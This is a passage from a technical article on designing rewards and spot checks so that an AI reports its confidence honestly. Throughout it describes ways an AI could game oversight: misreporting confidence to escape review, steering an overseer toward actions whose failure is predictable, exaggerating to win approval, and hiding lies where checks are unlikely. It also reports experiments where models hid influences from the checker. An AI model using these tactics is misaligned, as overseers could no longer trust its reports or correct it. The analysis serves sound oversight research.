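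To see why, suppose a student with competence p raises her report by a tiny amount ε. Her expected score after a retest barely changes, because it is flat around the honest report. If she escapes the retest, which happens with probability 1 − q(p), she gains ε. But her higher report also raises the chance of a retest by q′(p)·ε, and each retest costs her p − p², the gap between her reported grade and her expected score. For neither a slightly higher nor a slightly lower report to pay, the two effects must cancel:

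q′(p)·(p − p²) = 1 − q(p).

The solutions have the form 1 − q(r) = C(1 − r)/r, where C is a constant. If the teacher excuses 10% of the students who report 0.5, she must excuse 90% of those who report 0.1 and 190% of those who report 0.05, which is impossible. Any positive C leads to the same problem at a low enough report, so C must be zero, which means retesting everyone.

The appendix extends this conclusion to schemes that pay unchecked students r plus a constant, but the extension fails when the constant is positive. With a constant of 3/4, honesty is the best policy if the teacher retests with probability

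q(r) = 1 − √[(3 − 2r)/(3(1 + 2r))],

which rises from 0 for a report of 0 to two thirds for a report of 1. The price is generosity, since a student with a competence of 0.5 receives 0.83 on average.

### The linear and polynomial mechanisms

Meir and colleagues' own solution does not use a proper score for the students it retests. Instead, it chooses the check probability and the two payments so that their average is a proper score. In their linear mechanism, the teacher retests with probability r, pays 1/4 + r without a retest, and pays 2s − 3/4 after one. The expected payment is

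r·(2p − 3/4) + (1 − r)·(1/4 + r) = 1/4 + 2pr − r² = 1/4 + p² − (p − r)².

The penalty for misreporting is the same as it would be if every claim were checked and graded with the Brier score, even though neither payment encourages honesty by itself. The payment after a retest doesn't depend on the report, and the payment without one rewards exaggeration. A student with a competence of 0.7 who reports it honestly gets 0.95 if she isn't retested and 0.65 on average if she is. A higher report would raise her grade without a retest, but it would also make a retest more likely. The extra 1/4 ensures that an honest student's average grade is never below her competence.

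This mechanism checks confident reports most often, which is the opposite of confidence-based review. In the running example, it would need 76 checks on average, and its lowest payment would be −0.75.

The polynomial mechanism reduces the number of checks by allowing larger penalties. It has a whole-number parameter κ of at least 1 and a parameter θ between 0 and 1, and it checks with probability θ·r^(1/κ). Writing c for κ^κ/(κ + 1)^(κ+1), the payments are

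- without a check, c + [1/(κθ^(κ+1))] times the sum of (θ·r^(1/κ))^ℓ for ℓ from 1 to κ
- after a check, c + (1 + 1/κ)·s/θ − 1/(κθ^(κ+1)).

With κ and θ both equal to 1, this is the linear mechanism. With κ = 2 and θ = 0.5, the check probability is half the square root of r, and the payments are 0.148 + 2√r + r without a check and 3s − 3.852 after one. Multiplying these out gives an expected payment of

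0.148 + 1.5·p·√r − 0.5·r^1.5,

which is again highest at r = p, where it equals 0.148 + p^1.5. In general, an honest student averages c + p^(1+1/κ), which exceeds her competence by at most c. A larger κ therefore makes grades more accurate, while a smaller θ means fewer checks and harsher penalties.

If the teacher can't impose penalties, Meir and colleagues conjecture that no scheme of this kind beats choosing at random between retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks. Their more economical scheme, which uses a cut-off, relies on retests that reveal competence exactly. But checking a single claim reveals only whether it was true, which is weak evidence about whether the AI's belief was really 0.7.

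They also describe a scheme that needs no checks when everyone is honest, provided the teacher knows exactly how many students have each level of competence. If more students report a level than actually have it, the teacher retests everyone who reported the highest such level. This works for separate students because any one of them who lied would change the counts, but a single AI making all the claims could swap reports between claims and leave the counts the same.

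### Reweighting the score

An overseer who doesn't need unchecked claims to earn their reported value has a more general remedy. She can choose any check probability q(r) above zero, pay a constant d for unchecked claims, and pay

d + (S − d)/q(r)

for checked ones, where S is the proper score. The expected payment is then

q(r)·[d + (E[S] − d)/q(r)] + [1 − q(r)]·d = E[S].

The check probability cancels out, so the AI's incentives are the same as if the overseer checked everything. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, because each checked claim counts in inverse proportion to its probability of being checked. If the overseer checks a tenth of the claims with a given report, each checked claim counts as ten.

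With q = 0.1, d = 0.75 and scores between 0 and 1, the payment for a checked claim ranges from −6.75 to 3.25. An AI that gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7 gets 2.35 if the overseer checks the claim and it is true, −1.65 if she checks it and it is false, and 0.75 if she doesn't check it. Its average payment is 0.79, which equals its expected Brier score. If it reports 1 instead, it gets 3.25 for a checked claim that is true and −6.75 for one that is false, and its average payment falls to 0.70.

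The table compares the schemes in the running example when the AI is honest. Reweighting needs much smaller penalties than the polynomial mechanism for the same number of checks, partly because it doesn't guarantee that unchecked claims receive their reported value.

| Scheme | Average number of checks | Lowest possible payment |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 76 | −0.75 |
| Polynomial, κ = 2, θ = 0.5 | 43 | −3.85 |
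| Polynomial, κ = 2, θ = 0.115 | 10 | about −325 |
| Reweighted Brier score, q = 0.1, d = 0.75 | 10 | −6.75 |

Rare checks make the rewards noisy. Zhou and colleagues note that the variance of their own reweighted score grows roughly in proportion to 1/q. With q = 0.1 and a belief of 0.7, the standard deviation of the payment is 2.44 if d is zero but 0.59 if d is 0.75, because the weight multiplies a smaller difference when the default is close to the expected score. Over all 100 questions, an honest AI's total has a standard deviation of about 26 points with d at zero and 6.6 with d at 0.75. Honesty beats claiming certainty on every question by only 8.7 points on average, so a single round of ten checks may well reward the wrong policy. Training averages over many rounds, but noisier rewards require more of them.

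A penalty cap limits how rare the checks can be. If the lowest score is 0 and the overseer can't impose a payment below −ξ, q must be at least d/(d + ξ). With d = 0.75 and a cap of 1, she must check at least 43% of claims, and with a cap of zero she must check them all. She can avoid penalties by setting d to zero, but then, with q = 0.1, a checked claim earns up to 10 points and an unchecked one earns nothing. This makes the rewards noisier, as described above.

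Clipping large rewards undoes the repair. Suppose a developer uses q = 0.1 and d = 0.75 but clips every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. A checked true claim then earns the maximum reward of 1 for any report of about 0.526 or more, so a higher report only increases the loss if the claim is false. Every AI with a belief above 0.526 therefore does best by reporting about 0.526.

Reweighting also requires the overseer to know the real check probabilities. If reviewers skip half the checks on confident claims, the weights for those claims are wrong. The reviewers' verdicts must also be independent of the report. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) argues that a report may inform a decision but must not "write its own answer key". In the paper's Brier score example, an AI with a belief of 0.5 reports 0.6. If this persuades reviewers to mark such claims true 60% of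 the time, the AI's expected score rises from 0.75 to 0.76. Hiding the stated confidence from reviewers removes this particular influence.

### Why an unchecked report must pay least

The reweighting formula divides by q(r), so it can't handle a report that the overseer never checks. Suppose she checks every report below 0.9 and none above, with d at 0.75. An AI with a belief of 0.95 should receive an expected score of 0.9525 for reporting honestly, but it receives only d because no check can make up the difference. It will report just under 0.9 instead. Even a 1% chance of a check above 0.9 would restore honesty in theory, but the rewards for reports checked there would range from −74.25 to 25.75.

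*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses a similar condition for forecasts that influence which of several cases someone observes. Weighted scores remain strictly proper if every case has a positive probability of being observed, but may not if some case has zero probability.

Other schemes can leave a report unchecked only if every honest report earns at least as much on average as the unchecked one. Otherwise the AI would switch to the unchecked report, because it can always make that report and collect the payment, whatever it believes and whatever the truth. The linear mechanism meets this condition because the only report it never checks is 0, which pays 1/4, the lowest average payment for any honest report. Confidence-based review with full credit violates this condition because it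 gives its highest payment to the reports it never checks.

If a scheme leaves two different reports unchecked, it must give both the same reward, so an AI that believes one has no incentive to choose it over the other. A strictly proper scheme can therefore leave at most one report unchecked.

An overseer who insists on reviewing only doubtful claims could accept this indifference and reward reports of doubt. For example, she could give no reward for reports of 0.9 or more and score lower reports using Savage's construction with the curve (0.9 − p)². An AI with a belief of 0.7 would expect a reward of 0.04 for reporting it honestly, and one with a belief of 0.5 would expect 0.16, so neither would gain by reporting 0.9. But an AI that could choose its answers would get the highest reward by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting a probability of zero. The overseer could not offset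 this by adding a point for each correct answer, because she never learns which of the answers reported at 0.9 or more are correct.

### Reviewing doubtful outputs in practice

Review by confidence makes sense if the confidence is honest. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when it is worthwhile. If an output has probability p of being correct, an error costs L, a review costs c, and the output still has a probability h of being wrong after review, then review is worth its cost when

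p < 1 − h − c/L.

If an error costs 100, a review costs 5 and h is 0.02, the cut-off is 0.93. If an error costs only 10, the cut-off falls to 0.48. The rule treats p as known, so it doesn't account for an AI that changes its stated confidence in response to the cut-off.

When nothing rewards a model for escaping review, its stated confidence can save reviewers a lot of work, but other measures often do better. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used GPT-5-mini to divide the treatment histories of 136 cancer patients into successive lines of therapy. They then simulated reviews using decisions that clinicians had already made. Clinicians would have had to review 81.9% of patients in random order to bring the share of patients with an uncorrected error down to 5%, or 62.2% if they started with the patients on whom the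 model was least confident.

A confidence measure based on past reviews cut this to 44.6%. It estimates how likely a decision is to be wrong from how often clinicians have overturned the model on similar decisions, and uses a rougher estimate while there are few reviews. A model can't raise this measure just by stating higher confidence. Reviewing only the patients with errors would have taken 29.8%, but that would require knowing the answers in advance.

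Stated confidence is least useful when models are confidently wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that the confidence signal of a widely deployed on-device model was saturated and did not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, tested reviewing the 10–30% of answers that looked most doubtful. For models that tended to commit to answers too readily, a probe of their internal states caught more errors than any method based on their outputs.

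*Pinocchio* (2026) trained a separate system to estimate whether a model's answers were correct. It found many answers that the model had given with 100% confidence but that the system rated as less than 1% likely to be correct, and all of them were wrong. When the system sorted answers into three levels of confidence, the highest level contained 35–43% of the answers and only 9% of the errors. But answers at that level skipped review, and 10–12% of them were wrong.

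Errors that never enter the review queue can go unnoticed indefinitely. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two language models each selected the record that matched a merchant or answered that none did. The system sent 367 cases to review, but it accepted another 46 that it had wrongly labelled as having no match. Lowering the confidence threshold to zero did not change those 46 answers. The study concludes that an audit must sample accepted results as well as the queue.

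Finding no errors in a small sample may reveal little about the error rate. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), reviewers checked the 40 items with the lowest confidence and a random sample of 24 others. They confirmed 35 of the 40 low-confidence items and all 24 of the others. But at the usual 95% level, finding no errors in 24 items is consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%, which is close to the rate among the low-confidence items.

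*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) builds random checks of confident answers into the review policy. A cheap automatic check gives each answer a score. The system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to an expensive check. It also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the expensive check, because otherwise it could keep accepting wrong answers without finding out. It uses the results to adjust its two cut-offs, dividing each adjustment by the probability that the answer would be sent to the expensive check.

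On small Sudoku puzzles, this policy solved 43.1% with 2.87 thorough checks per puzzle, while checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.32. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the policy keeps error rates near their targets without any assumptions about the model or the quality of the quick check. The guarantee should therefore hold even if a model learns to get high scores from the quick check, although the policy may then need thorough checks more often. With random checks on one in ten of the confident answers, the proof needs about 100,000 wrong answers to guarantee that the rate of accepting them is within three percentage points of its target.

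Controlling errors doesn't alone give the AI a reason to report honestly, but the overseer can do both. In the running example, she could use eight checks on the 20 answers reported at 0.5 and two on the other 80. With an honest AI, this would find 4.35 errors on average, compared with five if all ten checks went to the most doubtful answers and 2.4 if she chose at random. If she fixed the check probabilities in advance at 0.4 for reports of 0.6 or less and 0.025 for the rest, reweighting would keep honest reporting the AI's best strategy. But with d at 0.75, the payment for a checked confident answer would range from −29.25 to 10.75.

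She can avoid such large rewards by separating correction from reward. Reviewers can correct doubtful answers without affecting the AI's reward, which is based only on a separate random sample of all the answers. The report then has no influence on the checks that determine the reward, so an ordinary proper score is enough. The drawback is that the reward isn't based on what reviewers learn from the doubtful answers.

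## When the report also decides what is done

Basing the reward on a random sample of claims works only if the overseer can find out whether the sampled claims are true. Acting on the AI's advice often prevents this. If an AI predicts that one drug will help a patient and another won't, the doctor prescribes the first, and nobody learns what the second would have done. The AI's report then determines which of its predictions anyone can check, even if the overseer checks everything she observes.

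Some advice doesn't have this problem. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so an overseer can grade a recommendation to take one even if she ignored it. Della Penna describes a score of this kind, equal to what the recommended action would have been worth given what happened. The overseer can't calculate it when the outcome depends on the action and she sees the result of only one action.

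### Steering towards a predictable failure

Suppose an overseer must choose between actions A and B. The AI reports each one's probability of success, and the overseer takes the action with the higher reported probability. She then sees whether it succeeds and rewards the AI according to the Brier score of its report for that action. The AI believes A would succeed with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.05.

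| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Chance of success | AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | A | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | B | 0.05 | 0.9525 |

The AI gains 0.16 points by leading the overseer to take an action that will almost certainly fail. Its report for B is honest, which the Brier score rewards, and its lie about A is never tested. An overseer who reviewed many such decisions would find the AI's forecasts accurate and might conclude that she had only bad options.

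The log score has the same flaw: its expected value is −0.61 for honesty and −0.20 for steering. The incentive to steer can be even stronger when there are many possible outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare a best action that leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability and another that is certain to end badly. With ten outcomes, the expected quadratic score of an honest forecast is 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

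### Paying more for success

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem in 2010 and introduced the decision rule, which specifies the action an overseer takes after each possible report. Chen and Kash (2011) recount in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* that Othman and Sandholm found a payment that removes the incentive to steer the decision when the rule is "take the action with the highest reported chance of success". The AI earns 2r − r² if the action succeeds and −r² if it fails, where r is the chance of success it reported for that action.

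This is the Brier score with an extra point for success, minus a constant. An honest report of p earns p² on average, so in the example honesty earns 0.49 and steering towards B earns 0.0025.

The overseer now learns which action is best and how likely it is to succeed, but not how good the alternative is. The AI could report anything below 0.7 for B without affecting its payment. If A became unavailable, the overseer would have no reason to trust the AI's report for B. No payment can solve this while she always takes the action with the highest report, because a small change in the report for B changes neither the action nor the outcome she sees.

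The payment also has to match the decision rule. Suppose A is the current policy, and the overseer will switch to B only if its reported chance of success is at least 0.1 higher. If the AI believes that A has a 0.5 chance of success and B has a 0.55 chance, it earns 0.25 on average by reporting honestly, because the overseer keeps A. If it reports 0.4 for A instead, the overseer switches to B and the AI earns 0.3025 on average. Chen and Kash's more general construction allows different payments for different actions. If an honest forecast of p for A earns (p + 0.1)² on average, the AI earns 0.36 when the overseer keeps A, so it has no reason to lie.

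### Giving every action a chance

The overseer can also learn about B by sometimes taking it. Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper score exists whenever every action has some chance of being taken, no matter what the AI reports. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the simplest version, in which the overseer grades the forecast for the action she took and divides the score by the chance that she would take that action (inverse-probability weighting).

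Suppose the overseer takes the action with the higher report 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. With the reweighted Brier score, an honest AI expects 0.79 + 0.9525 = 1.7425 points, the same as if the overseer had tried both actions. Reporting 0.01 for A lowers this to about 1.27. Randomising without reweighting wouldn't be enough. Under the ordinary Brier score, the AI would expect 0.81 points if it were honest and 0.89 if it lied, because it would still gain from making the more predictable action more likely.

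The overseer gets this information by sometimes taking the worse action, which lowers her chance of success from 0.7 to 0.635. If she took the worse action only 1% of the time, her chance of success would be 0.6935, but the reward when she did so could reach 100 points. Taking the worse action less often therefore makes the reward noisier.

Chen and Kash also describe a scheme that avoids very large scores. The overseer takes each action with probability proportional to its reported chance of success, so here she takes A 93% of the time. If the chosen action succeeds, whichever it is, the AI gains the sum of 2r − r² over all the reports. If it fails, the AI loses the sum of r². With honest reports, it gains 1.01 points or loses 0.49. The overseer's chance of success is 0.657, better than under the 90% rule. But she randomises most when the actions have similar reported chances. With chances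 of 0.7 and 0.6, she would take the worse action 46% of the time, lowering her average chance of success by 0.046.

A later version of this work, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), acknowledges the limitation that the overseer can learn the effects of all her options only if she does "not always act on this understanding".

The same requirement arises in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Advisers take turns updating a shared forecast for each action, and each earns the amount by which she improves the forecast for the action taken. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. The forecasts stand at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last adviser believes solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees with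 the forecast for wind. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction. Randomising and reweighting remove this incentive because they pay her, on average, for her improvements to both forecasts.

### Can the overseer keep her promise?

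Whether the loss from randomising is acceptable depends on the decision. A website can show a worse headline to one reader in a hundred without much harm, but a hospital can't give one patient in a hundred a treatment it expects to fail. If the worse action would cause a loss of 1,000, taking it 1% of the time causes an average loss of 10 per decision.

The AI must also believe that the overseer will keep her promise. After an honest report, she knows that taking B would lower her chance of success by 0.65, so she has a reason to break the promise. If the AI expects her to always take the action with the higher report, it will go back to steering. Under the payments for the 90% rule, it would earn 0.9525/0.9 = 1.06 for getting her to take B and only 0.88 for getting her to take A. An overseer who promises costly audits has a similar problem.

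She can make the promise more credible by having a program choose the action before she can intervene, or by randomising only among actions she considers acceptable. The second approach avoids the worst actions but leaves the AI's reports about the excluded ones untested. In training, a developer may be able to run both actions in a simulation. If the simulation is accurate, she can grade both forecasts and then take the better action in the real world.

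### Selling shares in the decision

Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what an overseer can learn from an AI's report if she always takes the action that looks best according to it. They prove that proper payments must amount to giving or selling the AI shares in the outcome, with each share paying in proportion to the value the overseer receives. An AI that owns shares has an incentive for the decision to go well. If it can buy them at a range of prices, the overseer can also infer how well it expects the decision to go from the number it buys.

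Under Othman and Sandholm's payment, for example, an AI that reports r in effect buys 2r shares for a total of r², and each share pays 1 if the action succeeds. The price of the next share is half the number already bought. An AI that gives the action a 0.7 chance of success therefore stops at 1.4 shares, when the price reaches 0.7. It pays 0.49 and expects to receive 0.98, for an average profit of 0.49. It gives action B only a 0.05 chance of success, so it would stop at 0.1 shares in B, for an average profit of 0.0025.

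The overseer could instead give the AI a fixed number of shares. The AI would then have a reason to recommend the best action, but no particular reason to state that action's chance of success correctly. Chen and colleagues also study paying only for a recommendation, and identify the overseer preferences for which this works. It works if the overseer wants the highest expected value, but not if they want an experiment whose result is as uncertain as a coin toss. The AI's expected payment for a recommendation changes at a constant rate with the chance of success, so it can't be highest at 50%.

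When there are only two outcomes, the expected value determines the whole forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that with more outcomes, the overseer can't give the AI a strict incentive to report anything about the recommended action's outcome beyond its expected value. For example, suppose a software update gains 1 if it works, loses 1 if it fails mildly and loses 10 if it fails badly. If the AI believes these outcomes have probabilities of 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03, it could report 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 instead. Both forecasts have an expected value of 0.51, so the AI would lose nothing by understating the risk of a bad failure.

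Rewarding accuracy about that risk would again favour actions with predictable outcomes. The overseer can limit this distortion by keeping the reward small. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a suitably scaled proper score to a payment based on the overseer's utility can restore the incentive to forecast correctly. If the AI holds one share and also earns w times the quadratic score, it will favour another action over the best one only if the other's expected value is less than w lower. An overseer who can tolerate a loss of 0.01 per decision could therefore set w at 0.01 and obtain honest forecasts of all the outcomes of the action she takes. However, other incentives can easily outweigh such a small reward.

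The overseer must also decide which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a software update that might exceed its target, meet it, fail mildly or fail badly. Combining the first two outcomes wouldn't change the decision, but combining the two kinds of failure would. An AI may know better than the overseer which distinctions matter. If she leaves out one that matters and keeps the old software as a result, she never sees what the update would have done and may not discover her mistake.

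Competition can help an overseer who won't randomise. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores several advisers against one another in a zero-sum game. The overseer takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any adviser. Suppose two AIs share the beliefs in the example and both report 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B. She takes B, and their scores are equal. If one of them instead reports 0.7 for A, she takes A, and that AI's expected Brier score is 0.48 points higher than its rival's. Steering her towards B is therefore not an equilibrium. The forecasts for untaken actions still don't affect the scores, so the AIs have no strict incentive to make those forecasts accurate.

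### Reports that earn permission to act

So far the AI has cared about the decision only because it affects the accuracy score. It may also have a stake in the decision itself, for instance if training rewards it for completing tasks and it needs permission to complete them. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts who care which decision the overseer makes, and its remedy is to compensate them so that they no longer gain by changing the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma ask what an overseer can do if she can't offer compensation and can only choose which reports to approve.

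In the model, the AI proposes an action, believes it will succeed with probability p and reports r. The value it places on approval, relative to the weight it gives to accuracy, is k. Under the Brier score, misreporting raises its expected penalty by (r − p)², so it is willing to exaggerate by up to √k to win approval.

Suppose approving an action is worth 2 to the overseer if it succeeds and −3 if it fails, while refusing it is worth 0. She breaks even at a success probability of 0.6, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. If k is 0.04, the AI will exaggerate by up to 0.2. If she approved every report of 0.6 or more, she would therefore approve proposals that the AI believes have only a 0.4 chance of success.

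Lovén and Tarkoma solve this by raising the approval threshold to 0.8, which they call the reserve report. An AI with a belief of 0.6 would lose 0.04 in accuracy by reporting 0.8, which is exactly what approval is worth to it, so it is indifferent between exaggerating and being refused. With any higher belief, it reports at least 0.8 and gets approval. If its belief is lower, it would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from approval, so it reports honestly. The overseer therefore approves the same proposals as if she could see the AI's beliefs.

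Suppose the AI's 100 answers in the running example are proposed actions. Its belief is 0.95 for 40 of them, 0.7 for another 40 and 0.5 for the remaining 20.

| Bar | Approved if the AI is honest | Value to the overseer | Approved if k = 0.04 | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The right bar depends on the scoring rule, but not on how many proposals the AI has at each level of belief. For any strictly proper score, the bar is the report at which an AI with the break-even belief would lose exactly k by exaggerating. With the log score, the bar in this example is about 0.731.

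The overseer could replace the sudden cut-off with a probability of approval that rises from 0 for a report of 0.7 to 1 for a report of 0.8, and the AI would get the same proposals through. But the probability must rise steeply enough to make the last part of the exaggeration worthwhile. If it rose more slowly on the way to 0.8, some AIs with beliefs just above 0.6 would report less than 0.8 and risk refusal. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the resulting loss is small when the slope is only slightly too low.

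The reports are still inflated. The AI reports 0.8 for all 40 proposals where its belief is 0.7. Since it would report the same number for any belief between 0.6 and 0.8, the overseer can't work out its belief by subtracting a correction. This doesn't matter if she uses the report only to decide on approval, but it does if a clinician later reads the number as a patient's risk or an insurer uses it to set a premium.

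A developer who controls the reward can restore honesty by subtracting 0.04 whenever the overseer approves an action. The AI then gets no net benefit from approval, and she can set the bar at 0.6. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every reward scheme that makes honesty optimal in this setting amounts to a proper score minus a deduction equal to the value of approval. Their reserve report is for when someone else has already fixed the reward.

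### When the reserve report fails

The overseer must announce the bar before the AI reports, and she must know k, which depends on how the AI was trained. With the bar at 0.8, beliefs as low as 0.5 would be admitted if the true k were 0.09, but only beliefs of at least 0.7 if it were 0.01. The model also covers only a single decision, so it leaves out any effect of a report on future approvals. Real AI systems may not follow the calculation exactly.

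If approval is too valuable to the AI, no bar on the AI's report works. Under the Brier score, an AI with a belief of 0.6 can expect to lose at most (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 by exaggerating, even if it reports 1. If approval is worth k = 0.25, AIs with beliefs just above 0.5 will gain by reporting 1. The overseer can make that report less valuable by approving it only 64% of the time and refusing every lower one. She then approves only proposals with beliefs above 0.6, but she also refuses 36% of those. The log score avoids this problem because its penalty for a false claim of certainty is unlimited.

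The reserve report also requires the overseer to score refused proposals, which may be impossible if nobody carries them out. If she gives a refused proposal a score of 0, the result depends on whether the Brier score is a reward or a penalty, as it does for abstention. Under the reward form, an AI with a belief of 0.5 expects 0.66 points for reporting 0.8, plus 0.04 for approval, so it would seek approval for all 100 proposals. Under the penalty form, it would seek approval only when its belief was above about 0.96, which is not the case for any of the 100.

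The overseer can solve this by giving the AI the right number of points when she refuses a proposal. Under the reward form, an AI with a belief of 0.6 expects 0.76 points for an honest report and 0.04 for approval. If it gets 0.80 points for a refusal and the bar is 0.6, only an AI with a higher belief gains by seeking approval, and its best report is then an honest one. But an AI that prefers refusal gets the same 0.80 points for any report below 0.6, so the overseer learns little about the proposals she refuses. She also can't tell from the approved proposals alone whether a wrong estimate of k is making her refuse good ones. To find out, she would have to try some refused proposals at random. In the running example, those proposals have a 0.5 chance of success, and she would lose 0.5 on average each time she tried one.

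## Random spot checks: how many checks and how large a penalty

Trying a refused proposal or rerunning an experiment uses the overseer's resources, so she will want to do it as rarely as she can. In a *spot check*, she checks a claim that she picks at random after the AI has committed to its claims. She may need many spot checks to find falsehoods, but a few can remove the AI's incentive to make false claims if the penalty is large enough.

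### The chance of finding a falsehood

Suppose 5 of an AI's 100 claims are false, and the overseer draws ten claims at random. She misses all five only if they are among the 90 claims she leaves out, which has a probability of

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.584.

She therefore finds at least one false claim about 42% of the time. If the AI picks the ten claims, it can pick only true ones, and then she finds no false claims.

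An overseer who checks ten of 100 claims at random has a 10% chance of finding a lone false claim and a 94% chance of finding at least one of 24 false claims. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of five false claims, the overseer would need to check 45.

When there are many claims, the number of random checks needed to find a false one depends much more on the share that is false than on the total. If 5% of a million claims are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, and if 1% are false, 299 checks do. But if only one claim in the million is false, the overseer would have to check 950,000 for the same chance. Random checks can therefore reveal frequent lying but are unlikely to find a single important lie, so the overseer has to rely on deterrence for rare lies.

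### The penalty that makes a falsehood unprofitable

Suppose the AI gains g if the overseer accepts a false claim and loses L if she catches it, while not making the claim earns 0. If she checks each claim with probability q, a lie is worth (1 − q)g − qL on average. The AI doesn't gain by lying if

q(g + L) ≥ g.

The penalty must be at least g when q is 0.5, 9g when q is 0.1, and 99g when q is 0.01.

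In *Crime and punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) treated the chance of catching an offender and the size of the punishment as things the public chooses. The public sets the chance of catching offenders through its spending on police and courts. A society that wants to spend less on detection can punish more harshly instead.

Economists later applied similar reasoning to audits of what people report. In Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, only the owner of some goods knows how much she has, unless someone pays to verify it. This offers one explanation for simple debt contracts, in which the lender audits only borrowers who say they can't repay the agreed sum. All the reports that escape an audit cost the borrower the same amount, so she has no reason to prefer one over another. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied random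 audits in 1989, and Meir and colleagues describe that setting as the closest to their own.

The penalty has to grow as checks become rarer only because the AI keeps the gain g when a lie goes unchecked. An overseer who controls the whole reward can remove that gain by paying the same amount for every unchecked claim, whatever it says. She can't remove all of it if part comes from elsewhere, for instance from a user who believes a false statement that the work is finished and gives the AI a high rating.

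A penalty of 9g with one check in ten also deters only claims that the AI knows to be false. If it gives a claim a probability p of being true, asserting it is worth g − q(1 − p)(g + L), which in this case equals pg. The AI therefore gains by asserting anything with some chance of being true. To stop it from asserting claims below a threshold t, the overseer needs

q(1 − t)(g + L) ≥ g.

At t = 0.75, the penalty must be at least 3g if she checks every claim, as under threshold scoring, and at least 39g if she checks one claim in ten.

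Honest work may also take more effort than a convincing lie. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which studies proposals by language-model agents, includes the cost of preparing each kind of report. If an honest report costs 0.5g more than a false one, the right side of the deterrence condition rises to 1.5g, and with one check in ten the penalty must be at least 14g. (The paper's own inequality has the signs of the two costs the wrong way round.)

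The overseer could instead impose one penalty on a whole batch of claims. Suppose that if she catches any lie among 100 claims, the AI forfeits its gains from all its lies and pays a fixed penalty. With ten random checks, the penalty must be at least 9g to deter one lie, but only 7g to deter five and 1.4g to deter 24. A penalty that deters one lie therefore also deters larger numbers of lies.

Batch penalties work badly when honest mistakes look like lies. In the running example, an honest AI expects to get 24 of 100 answers wrong, so ten checks would nearly always trigger the penalty. Batch penalties work better for statements that an honest AI can always get right, such as whether it ran a test.

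### What a spot check requires

These calculations assume that the AI fixes its claims before the draw, cannot predict the draw and cannot fool the check.

If the AI can revise its claims after learning which ten the overseer drew, it can correct those and leave the rest. She then finds no errors, so no penalty is large enough to help. Keeping a copy of the claims where the AI can't alter it prevents this, but the copy should include the supporting work. Otherwise, an AI that says it has analysed 100 datasets but hands over an analysis only on request can do the ten she asks for and skip the other 90.

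A predictable draw lets the AI put its false claims where the overseer won't look. If she checks every tenth claim, it can lie in the other nine. If she draws ten of 100 claims at random but always from the first 50, each of those 50 has a one-in-five chance of being checked. The average across all 100 is still one in ten, but the AI can lie in the last 50 without risk. Deterrence depends on the lowest check probability that the AI can identify. The overseer can announce the probabilities, as long as the outcome of the draw stays secret.

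Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's report affects how likely it is to be checked. They asked language models to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. To check a rating, they changed the rated part of the question three times and measured the share of those changes that altered the answer. The penalty was the squared difference between the rating and this share, and unchecked ratings had no penalty.

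With only three trials, the measurement is noisy, so even an honest rating can lose points. If changing a part alters the answer half the time, an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average when checked. Suppose the overseer allocates checks in proportion to the ratings, because she cares most about the parts rated important. A model that rates every part at zero then avoids all checks and loses nothing.

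A simulated agent chose the ratings that maximised its expected score. Under proportional checks, it rated 63.1% of the parts honestly and the other 36.9% at zero. When the ratings didn't affect the checks, it was always honest. Reserving 10% of the checks for parts chosen without regard to the ratings raised the share of honest ratings to about 98% on the same budget.

Reserving 10% of the checks for random spot checks isn't always enough. Suppose every part alters the answer half the time. An AI that rates its parts honestly uses the whole budget and loses 0.083 points per check. An AI that rates every part zero faces only the reserved tenth of the checks but loses 0.333 points in each, or 0.033 averaged over the whole budget. Rating every part zero therefore still loses less, and the reserve would have to exceed 25% to change that.

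Five Qwen and DeepSeek models responded to the same incentive, but mainly when the researchers listed the expected payoff of each option. With that list, the models overwhelmingly hid the influences under proportional checks and reported them honestly under independent ones. They chose the honest report much less often when given only a description of the checking rule. Training could still teach a model to hide influences without the list.

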